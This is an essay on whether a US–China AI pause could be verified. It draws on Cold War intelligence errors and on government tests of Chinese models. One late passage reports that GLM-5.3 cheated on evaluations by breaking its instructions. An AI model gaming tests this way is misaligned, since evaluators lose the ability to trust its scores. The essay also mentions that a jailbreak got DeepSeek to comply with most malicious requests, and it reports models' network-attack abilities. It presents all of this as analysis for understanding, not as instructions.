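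Biological weapons are a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them and then ran a very large secret programme in laboratories that satellites could not see into. Western governments learned much of its scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Training a frontier model is harder to hide because it needs much more equipment, but what the model can do, or an accident with it, may be just as easy to hide.

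The British proposals mostly concern things that satellites cannot detect, such as whether a laboratory tested a model properly or reported an incident. Checking these requires access to the laboratory. In October 2026, according to Lin, Anthropic let six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, see about as much as the company's own risk staff do. METR can publish what it learns without Anthropic's permission, although Anthropic can make it withhold some kinds of information, such as details of how the models are built. A Chinese laboratory would find it far harder to give foreigners such access, and so would an American one if the testers were Chinese. An agency could still roughly check incident reports against what its sources tell it.

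### Cheating and refusal

The main objection is that China will refuse to take part, or will sign and then cheat. Ratcliffe, who said in December that he trusted no rival leader, would presumably expect one or the other. Hotlines between the two sides have failed before. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

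One reply is that a government does not need to trust its rival if it can catch cheating early enough. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that verification is effective if it detects a militarily significant violation in time to respond. If the estimate that China is seven months behind is right, and American laboratories stopped while a Chinese one secretly continued at its old pace, the Chinese laboratory would catch up in about seven months. American agencies would have a little less than that to detect the work and persuade their government to act. They could probably spot a huge new data centre in that time. But if AI sped up research so much that the Chinese laboratory did seven months' work in two, they would have less than two months, and they might easily miss a secret training run in an existing building.

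The risk that China would refuse a freeze is harder to address, because a freeze would leave it seven months behind, which is a good reason to refuse. A limit above both countries' current capabilities would be fairer, since both could develop up to it. But it would let China catch up, so Americans who want to keep the lead would object instead.

However, a state that cheated would gain little from many of Metreweli's proposals. If China lied on a hotline, Britain would have lost little by setting one up. Testing a British or American model for dangerous abilities is worthwhile whatever Chinese laboratories do. Cheating is a much stronger objection to a pause than to hotlines or incident reports.

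### Pausing only if China does

The day after the Doha speech, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote on X that American companies should not pause AI development unless China did too, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low" but said "we should try". He thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety. That is well over seven months, so the United States would probably lose its lead if it paused alone for that long.

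Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Anthropic's CEO would support a pause only if it could be verified. This condition makes intelligence essential to any pause, because American agencies would have to do most of the verifying if Chinese laboratories did not admit inspectors. A company can take smaller steps without waiting for others. Anthropic had just announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, which delays that work by at most two weeks each time.

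Amodei thinks a slowdown is more realistic than a pause. He expects democracies to constrain China with security measures and export controls, and China to limit its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party. Chinese self-restraint is plausible, since a party that censors the internet has reason to fear systems it cannot control. But constraining China makes an agreement less likely, because Chinese officials will not easily believe that a plan to hold their country back is meant for everyone's safety.

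Beijing and Washington had already reacted badly to an earlier version of Amodei's plan. In September, he published an essay that called on the industry to slow down and asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry dismissed it as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), and President Trump attacked Amodei over it (*Politicians to Humanity*, 2026). So even if Beijing accepted Amodei's condition, it could not be sure that Washington would keep its side of the bargain.

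The British proposals would require less of China and may be better received there. At a forum in Hong Kong two days after Burnham announced the compact, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, rejected the American calls for a slowdown, saying "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). But Gao also wanted rules that make AI systems trustworthy, and *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the Chinese experts favoured global cooperation. The compact's four guardrails are compatible with these positions. Gao advises the government but does not speak for it, so his remarks are only weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators might accept.

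Chinese state media have been more suspicious of the Americans' motives. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, accepted that AI safety needs global discussion but concluded that the American companies wanted a slowdown to protect their market dominance. It pointed out that the same companies were still buying computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares to the public.

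## The view that claims about rivals are often exaggerated

Many American critics also distrust the companies' motives, but they think the companies exaggerate the threat from China. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. If the officials had believed Altman and put the claim in an assessment, it would have reached politicians with an agency's authority behind it.

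Sceptics hold that claims about China's secret work tend to exaggerate it, though they may still think China is strong and hostile. Almost no such claim about AI has been tested by a full inspection of the foreign laboratory, so sceptics rely heavily on older cases in which the facts later became known.

### The German atomic bomb

In June 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". American bombs would not be ready until a year later. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had seen no intelligence on German work. He assumed that German physicists were as able as American ones and might have started earlier. His warning also supported his request to speed up his own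 project.

The assumption was reasonable, since the Germans knew the basic physics. But that same month, Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recount in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

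By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic bomb project was making no real progress. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily track the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was not persuaded. In January 1944, he wrote that reports of German uranium supplies, and German scientists' early interest in the subject, had to be "explained away" before the Allies could safely disregard the threat.

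The Alsos mission of American scientists and intelligence officers followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, examined documents and laboratories, questioned scientists and had river water tested for radioactivity. In November 1944, he concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb project, apparently had doubts until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had captured the German scientists and their materials, including a small experimental reactor at Haigerloch that Heisenberg's team had been trying to complete. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had already left the American project because there was no longer a race.

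Exaggerated claims about Germany's atomic bomb program persisted long after the war. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), a study in the CIA's own journal, described Heisenberg as having been "on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him.

The Allies' fear of a German atomic bomb is a better example of slow correction than of foolish alarm. Belfield and Ruhl think American scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. By 1944 the Allies knew much more, but Groves wanted proof that there was no German bomb, which was nearly impossible to get without entering the country.

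### The missile gap

In 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets were far ahead in missiles, and John F. Kennedy used the "missile gap" against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed the episode in 1968 in papers that the agency filed as *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). He wrote that the intelligence estimates had "grossly overestimated" the coming Soviet force:

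| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | Probably 140 to 200 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | September 1961 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | About 50 launchers | Mid-1961 |

The February 1960 forecast was therefore about six to twenty times too high, even by the agencies' own later figures. The correction came largely from Corona, the first American spy satellites, which began returning photographs in August 1960. The September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department Office of the Historian, 1961), still has its passages on sources cut out, but the analysts wrote that they now had good coverage of more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be.

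Even the 1961 estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet ICBMs was somewhat high, according to Stoertz. Belfield and Ruhl use a figure of four, against about 40 American ICBMs, from the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser. Ellsberg attributed that figure to the 1961 estimate. The estimate's published text gives the higher range, but four is probably closer to the truth.

Analysts estimating the Soviet ICBM force knew at the time that they were guessing. In February 1961, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, drafted a note for the CIA director saying that the evidence on how many ICBMs the Soviets had built was so fragmentary that "we would prefer to pass over it completely" and give no numbers. The analysts gave numbers because military planners needed them. They could monitor Soviet test flights but could not search such a large country for launch sites, and they reasoned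 that a lack of firm evidence of missiles did not mean a lack of missiles. That reasoning was fair in 1958, when they could see very little, but much harder to defend once they could see half of the likely area and had found only a few sites. Even then, the Air Force predicted about 250 launchers by mid-1963, twice the top of the other agencies' range.

The agencies had a good idea of the missile's range and warhead. Their main mistake was to assume that Soviet leaders would want as many of the missiles as they could build. The agencies later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of this cumbersome model and wait for a better one.

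The satellites confirmed the same analysts' estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them within range of Europe. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, did better on ICBMs but rather badly on medium-range missiles. Neither group always guessed high. They made different assumptions where they lacked evidence, and some were wrong.

### The American germ weapons that did not exist

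On 25 November 1969, President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and signed the convention banning such weapons in April 1972. Many people in the secret Soviet programme believed that the Americans had hidden their programme rather than ended it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that former scientists from the Soviet laboratories recalled compulsory KGB briefings at which officers told them so. A Soviet delegation toured former American weapons buildings in August 1972, but its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet experts were still checking in December 1991, when Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, visited Fort Detrick in Maryland with colleagues, the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported.

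American intelligence had encouraged the mistake. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its weapons work. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). At the end of 1971, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme.

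The false belief may not have caused the expansion. In their 2012 history of the programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the belief "may have led to" a huge increase in Soviet work on anthrax, as the Bangor Daily News (2012) reported. But in 2014, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the American messages had not affected the decision to break the convention. The Communist Party documents he had seen never mention the messages, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and so are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

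The Soviet case is better evidence that people find claims about a rival's weapons useful. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from raw reports that the American biological weapons programme was over. He adds that Soviet military intelligence often gave the generals vastly exaggerated figures on American forces, which helped the generals get money for the weapons they wanted. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to persuade the leadership to back the new Soviet programme, reportedly said that nobody in the party would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal. According to several scientists who knew him, Ovchinnikov cared little about the weapons and mainly wanted influence and research money.

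In this case, Soviet officials exaggerated what the United States was doing. Chinese agencies could be making similar mistakes about OpenAI or Anthropic today, and outsiders would not be able to tell.

### The bomb that came early

The first Soviet atomic bomb complicates the sceptics' history, because American intelligence underestimated how soon it would come. On 20 September 1949, CIA analysts issued a paper repeating that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets had already tested one on 29 August, and an American weather plane had collected radioactive dust from the test on 3 September. President Truman announced the test on 23 September (Burr 2009).

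The analysts' most probable date, mid-1953, was almost four years too late, and their earliest possible date, mid-1950, was about ten months too late. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only "a few months" and that the agency had not been surprised. A senator then read out the mid-1953 estimate.

Steury shows that the analysts' estimates had become more precise and less accurate over time. In October 1946, they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and by July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953. They trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union was short of good uranium ore, and they thought Western export controls were keeping equipment out. They also based their timetable on the American project, making too little allowance for Soviet spies or for the great advantage of knowing that a bomb could work.

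The analysts had better evidence but made little use of it. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no known use on such a scale except to extract uranium metal from its ore, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that the Soviets could not have that much ore.

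Three overestimates and one underestimate do not prove a bias towards exaggeration, especially since people remember these cases because the errors were so large. In the 1970s, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers with what the Soviets later built, and found that the forecasts had been too low for much of the 1960s. In *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, Trachtenberg (2020) uses Wohlstetter's work to dispute the idea that the United States drove the arms race. The forecasters may have been overcorrecting for the missile gap, which the surprises of 1949 and 1957 may have helped to cause.

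The German and Soviet bomb estimates were wrong in opposite directions, but both were made by people who knew little about the foreign programme and assumed it would resemble their own. Compton assumed that the Germans would make the same choice the Americans were making, so he expected a German bomb too soon. The CIA's analysts expected a Soviet bomb too late because they assumed that the Soviets would take as long as the Americans had.

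The case for a bias is stronger when applied to how people use estimates. Compton, the US Air Force and the Soviet generals all had something to gain from a high figure, while few people in these cases gained from a low one. The US Army sometimes did, because it competed with the Air Force for missile funding, and Stoertz notes that the Army's representative often dissented in favor of lower estimates.

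Underestimating a rival can also do harm. The shock of the first Soviet atomic test helped bring about NSC 68, an April 1950 report that called for massive American military spending. Discounting every claim about Chinese AI could lead to a similar overreaction when one turns out to be true.

### How exaggeration arises

An analyst can exaggerate a rival's capabilities even when each of her assumptions looks reasonable. Suppose she wants to estimate how powerful a model a Chinese laboratory is training. She needs to know how many chips it has, how fast they are, how much of the time they run, how long the training will last and how efficient the method is. To be safe, she sets each figure 50 per cent too high. If the five figures multiply together, her estimate will be 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times the true value. If a minister then asks for the worst case, the estimate will be higher still.

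Another cause is that a missed threat usually does more harm than a false alarm. Let M be the harm from failing to prepare for a real threat, F the harm from preparing for an imaginary one, and p the probability that the threat is real. Preparing makes sense when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or when p is greater than F/(F + M). If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, a government should prepare for any threat with more than a 5 per cent chance of being real. Most such alarms could turn out to be false without anyone having reasoned badly. This reasoning is a good defence of the Manhattan Project, at least in 1942.

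This reasoning is a weaker defence of an AI race, because a false alarm may do great harm. If racing an imaginary rival leads laboratories to skip safety tests and ruins the chance of an agreement, the harm from a false alarm (F) could be nearly as large as the harm from missing a real threat (M), and the probability needed to justify acting would rise towards 50 per cent. People who think frontier AI is mainly an advantage tend to estimate F as lower than people who think it a shared danger, so the two groups could agree on the probability in an assessment and still disagree about what to do.

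The formula also does not excuse an official who believes the chance is 5 per cent but talks as if it were 95. Wellerstein notes that uncertainty about a German bomb was convenient for Groves, because even a small chance of one could justify nearly anything.

Missing a threat also hurts an official's career more than exaggerating one. In late 1950 the CIA abolished the office that had missed the Soviet bomb, and that failure was the main specific complaint against it. The office that managed the exaggerated estimates of Soviet missiles survived until 1973.

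Palantir and Scale AI, two companies that sell AI to the American military, repeatedly warned about China while pressing the Pentagon to spend more on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022, according to Transformer. The companies had reason to give these warnings whether or not they were true, so the warnings are poor evidence on their own. This doesn't show that the warnings were false or that they caused the spending.

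Rivals can also exaggerate their own capabilities. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles, and American analysts wrote in 1961 that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". AI capabilities may be even easier to exaggerate. The engineer Missy Cummings, whom Belfield and Ruhl quote, argues that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and that others may then waste much effort trying to match it. Progress is harder to fake with an open-weight model, which anyone can test, than with a model that a laboratory claims to be holding back.

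Some people also have an interest in playing the threat down. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls American export controls "misguided". A reader who discounts Palantir's warnings as self-interested should discount Nvidia's reassurances too.

### Talk of a race

In 2017, after China had published its AI plan, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race could be dangerous in itself. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of this rhetoric from those of an actual race, which gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and makes conflict between states more likely. The rhetoric can help start a race, because a government that hears a rival talk about winning will probably assume that the rival is trying to win. They thought the race was partly real, since companies were already competing for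 a small pool of researchers and states were announcing large ambitions.

Chatham House (2023) added that a government in a hurry might set aside its own ethical rules for AI, or keep them only as a way of getting ahead. There is a little evidence of the effect in China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, an American researcher, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in July 2025 said the new plan had made life very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails. This is only one conversation, but it is what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would have predicted. Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

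Belfield and Ruhl focus mostly on the lasting effects of a mistaken race. In their view, the rush to close the missile gap hastened the point at which a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The Manhattan Project also gave Soviet spies something to steal, which sped up the Soviet bomb. They still want states to gather more intelligence on their rivals, and officials to read it calmly.

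Part of their reassurance about AI is out of date. In 2022, they cited American and allied dominance in chips, research and talent as reasons not to panic. The United States still has far more computing power, but the best Chinese models are now only some months behind. A claim of a "gap" that was exaggerated in 2022 could accurately describe some area of AI a few years later, so old rebuttals need to be checked as much as old warnings.

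One reply to the sceptics is that AI is different from missiles. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the first country to reach AGI would gain such an advantage that both Washington and Beijing have reason to rush, even if both believe the technology is unsafe. A sceptic cannot answer this by showing that officials exaggerated Soviet missiles, because the argument is about incentives. But incentives affect a government only if it recognises them. American analysts in the 1950s thought that Soviet leaders had every reason to build hundreds of ICBMs at once, yet those leaders decided to wait.

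### What Beijing is trying to do

The sceptics' best current evidence concerns China's aims. On 16 April 2026, Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. This was not what the committee most expected to hear, given the hearing's title, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

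In his account, China is running several races of its own:

- **Efficiency:** Chinese laboratories have fewer chips, so they work hard on getting more out of them. Many of their models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word or part of a word, which saves computing.
- **Adoption:** They publish open-weight models free of charge. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.
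- **Physical AI:** China wants AI in robots, cars and drones, where its factories give it an advantage. One Chinese company, Unitree, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.
- **Chips:** Chinese suppliers had 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had 90 per cent or more.

The spending fits this account. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan said the United States would have a decisive advantage if the contest were only about computing power and AGI. But low spending may not reflect Chinese companies' aims, because they are short of money and cannot freely buy the best chips. Some might spend far more on AGI if they could.

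Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes the same case, that Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress", but this is also Chan's argument, so it is not a second opinion. Official documents are better support. AI Plus, China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one national project, as Transformer points out. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less dramatic ambition. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise found Chinese officials focused on spreading AI at home in a form the state can monitor and steer.

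However, China's leading private laboratories do say they want AGI, as Chan acknowledged about DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts AGI ahead of profit, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). He repeatedly told investors so while raising money in May (Jiang, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, 2026). In November, one of the company's engineers said that DeepSeek had released some of its software to help AGI arrive sooner, and that its opponent was time rather than other developers (Yicai Global, *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*).

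Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, has put money behind its stated goal of AGI. Jiang (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, reported in July that the company was choosing AGI over quick profits. In an internal letter, its founder, Tang Jie, set out a two-year plan to work on long tasks, teams of autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and safety. Two days before the letter, the company had sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion, about US$4 billion, which it planned to spend by the end of 2027, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). Zhipu had previously raised about US$2 billion in total. These sums are still small beside American spending, but they make Zhipu's goal more believable than an announcement alone would.

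China's leaders are interested in more than AI's economic benefits. Chan told the committee that the Chinese military and security services have long wanted AI for attack and defence. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, interpreted Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 as part of a push to make AI a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. In November, an article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. The article may have reflected only the journal's view, and it did not call for a slowdown, but it is no longer safe to assume that nobody senior in Beijing thinks about such systems.

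Chan's evidence is good reason to doubt that the Chinese government had a crash programme for AGI in the spring of 2026, but much weaker reason to doubt that Chinese laboratories are building powerful models. A model trained to write software for factories may also be good at breaking into computers, even if its owner did not intend that.

Aims can also change faster than capabilities. German leaders gave up on a wartime bomb in a month, and Chinese leaders could adopt AGI as a national goal just as quickly. They would then need chips, power stations and data centres on roughly the American scale, which would take far longer and be much harder to hide.

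## How well agencies can measure a foreign laboratory's progress

Agencies can estimate what a Chinese laboratory could build from its chips and power stations, and they can often test what it has already built by downloading its models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have all published open-weight models, which government testers can run on their own machines without asking the developer. For models that a laboratory has not released, agencies depend on much weaker evidence.

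### Testing released models

The main official tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. By December 2026 it had a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties assessing "adversary" systems and working with the intelligence agencies on evaluations. It publishes its results on Chinese models:

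| Published | Chinese models | American models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | None given |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | None given |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
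| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (hacking only) | The American models best at hacking | None given |

The figures for GLM-5.2 come from the release dates of the American models that CAISI found most similar to it.

The first evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and in software engineering and hacking it solved over 20 per cent more tasks. DeepSeek's models were also easier to misuse. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

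In December, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both solved 40 per cent of the hacking tasks in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent. However, Kimi scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one maths test.

CAISI (2026) first put a number of months on the gap in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It adapted item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

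p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and maths. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. The best American models had reached V4's level about eight months earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

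DeepSeek's own results looked much better. On benchmarks the company chose, V4 roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Both comparisons could be accurate because they use different tasks, but an official could quote either one as the definitive measure of how far China lags.

The next Chinese model to cause a stir was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working through long tasks by itself, and that prominent people in Silicon Valley had praised it. Z.ai claimed slightly less, placing it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. Three weeks later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but well short of Opus 4.8 on several tests. The scores, in per cent, were:

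| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking browser software) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
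| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

All the models score close to full marks on the last two tests, so those results are little help in judging who is ahead. The large gaps are in hacking and on PortBench, a private test that CAISI built.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined the American testers to assess it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of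 ten. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended businesses once someone had given it a way in, although the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI has separately tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on simulated networks and on narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and it is the subject of the latest item on a Chinese model in NIST's news list. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This fits Z.ai's own results. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai gave the model an ExploitBench score of 54.4 per cent, against 78 per cent for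 Anthropic's Mythos 5. In July, CAISI had measured 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, though Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently.

### Weak points in the tests

Laboratories train their models to do well on well-known tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice across the industry, with many companies buying training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. It adds that high scores directly affect the share prices of Chinese developers. A model can therefore look closer to the frontier than it would seem to someone using it for new work. CAISI responds by including tests that developers have not seen. It also committed to its list of benchmarks before it had V4's results. But only two of the nine benchmarks in the V4 evaluation were unseen by developers, and outsiders cannot check whether a private test is fair.

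Models sometimes cheat on tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke its instructions in tests by the security company Irregular. A tester who looks only at the answers will score such a model too highly.

Testers can also score a model too low. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 per cent worse on maths without a special prompt that Z.ai had supplied. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in one July evaluation and 24 per cent in the other. Limits on how long a model may work also affect scores, and a foreign government willing to spend more on each task might get better results from the same model. Official scores are best read as what a competent tester got from a model within a certain budget.

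Agencies also struggle to assess models quickly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. It and the British institute assessed Kimi K3 in a week, but they ran only a few tests and based their overall hacking score on a single benchmark. Within 72 hours, testers could probably add little to the developer's own numbers.

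Some readers will doubt that CAISI is neutral. NIST (2026) lists supporting the adoption of American AI abroad among the center's focus areas, along with tracking competition with China. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The evaluation was more useful than his statement, and later ones included findings favorable to Chinese models. CAISI found that V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other open-weight models. It also reproduced the developers' own scores on some public tests to check that it was running their models properly. CAISI's choice of tasks is a bigger concern than the honesty of its scores.

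### What a lag in months means

CAISI measures the American lead by how long ago American models were as capable as Chinese models are now. A minister who asks about the lead wants to know how long China will need to match today's American models. These two periods are equal only if both countries progress at the same pace.

The V4 results show how much estimates of the time Chinese models need to catch up depend on their assumed rate of progress. American models gained about 460 points in eight months, or about 57 a month. At the same rate, Chinese models would reach GPT-5.5's level in eight months. At 40 points a month, they would need eleven and a half months.

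The lag in months can also shrink without China catching up in ability. If American progress had been twice as fast, the last 460 points would have taken four months instead of eight. A Chinese model 460 points behind would then be four months behind, although it would be no closer in ability. An official who reported that China had halved the American lead would be right about the time but would probably mislead listeners about the gap in ability.

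The published margins of error also understate the uncertainty. CAISI gives V4 and GPT-5.5 a margin of 28 points each, so the difference between them is uncertain by about 40 points, or roughly three weeks of American progress. These margins reflect chance variation in the results but not uncertainty about which tasks should count, which is much larger. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks changed the estimated lag by six months.

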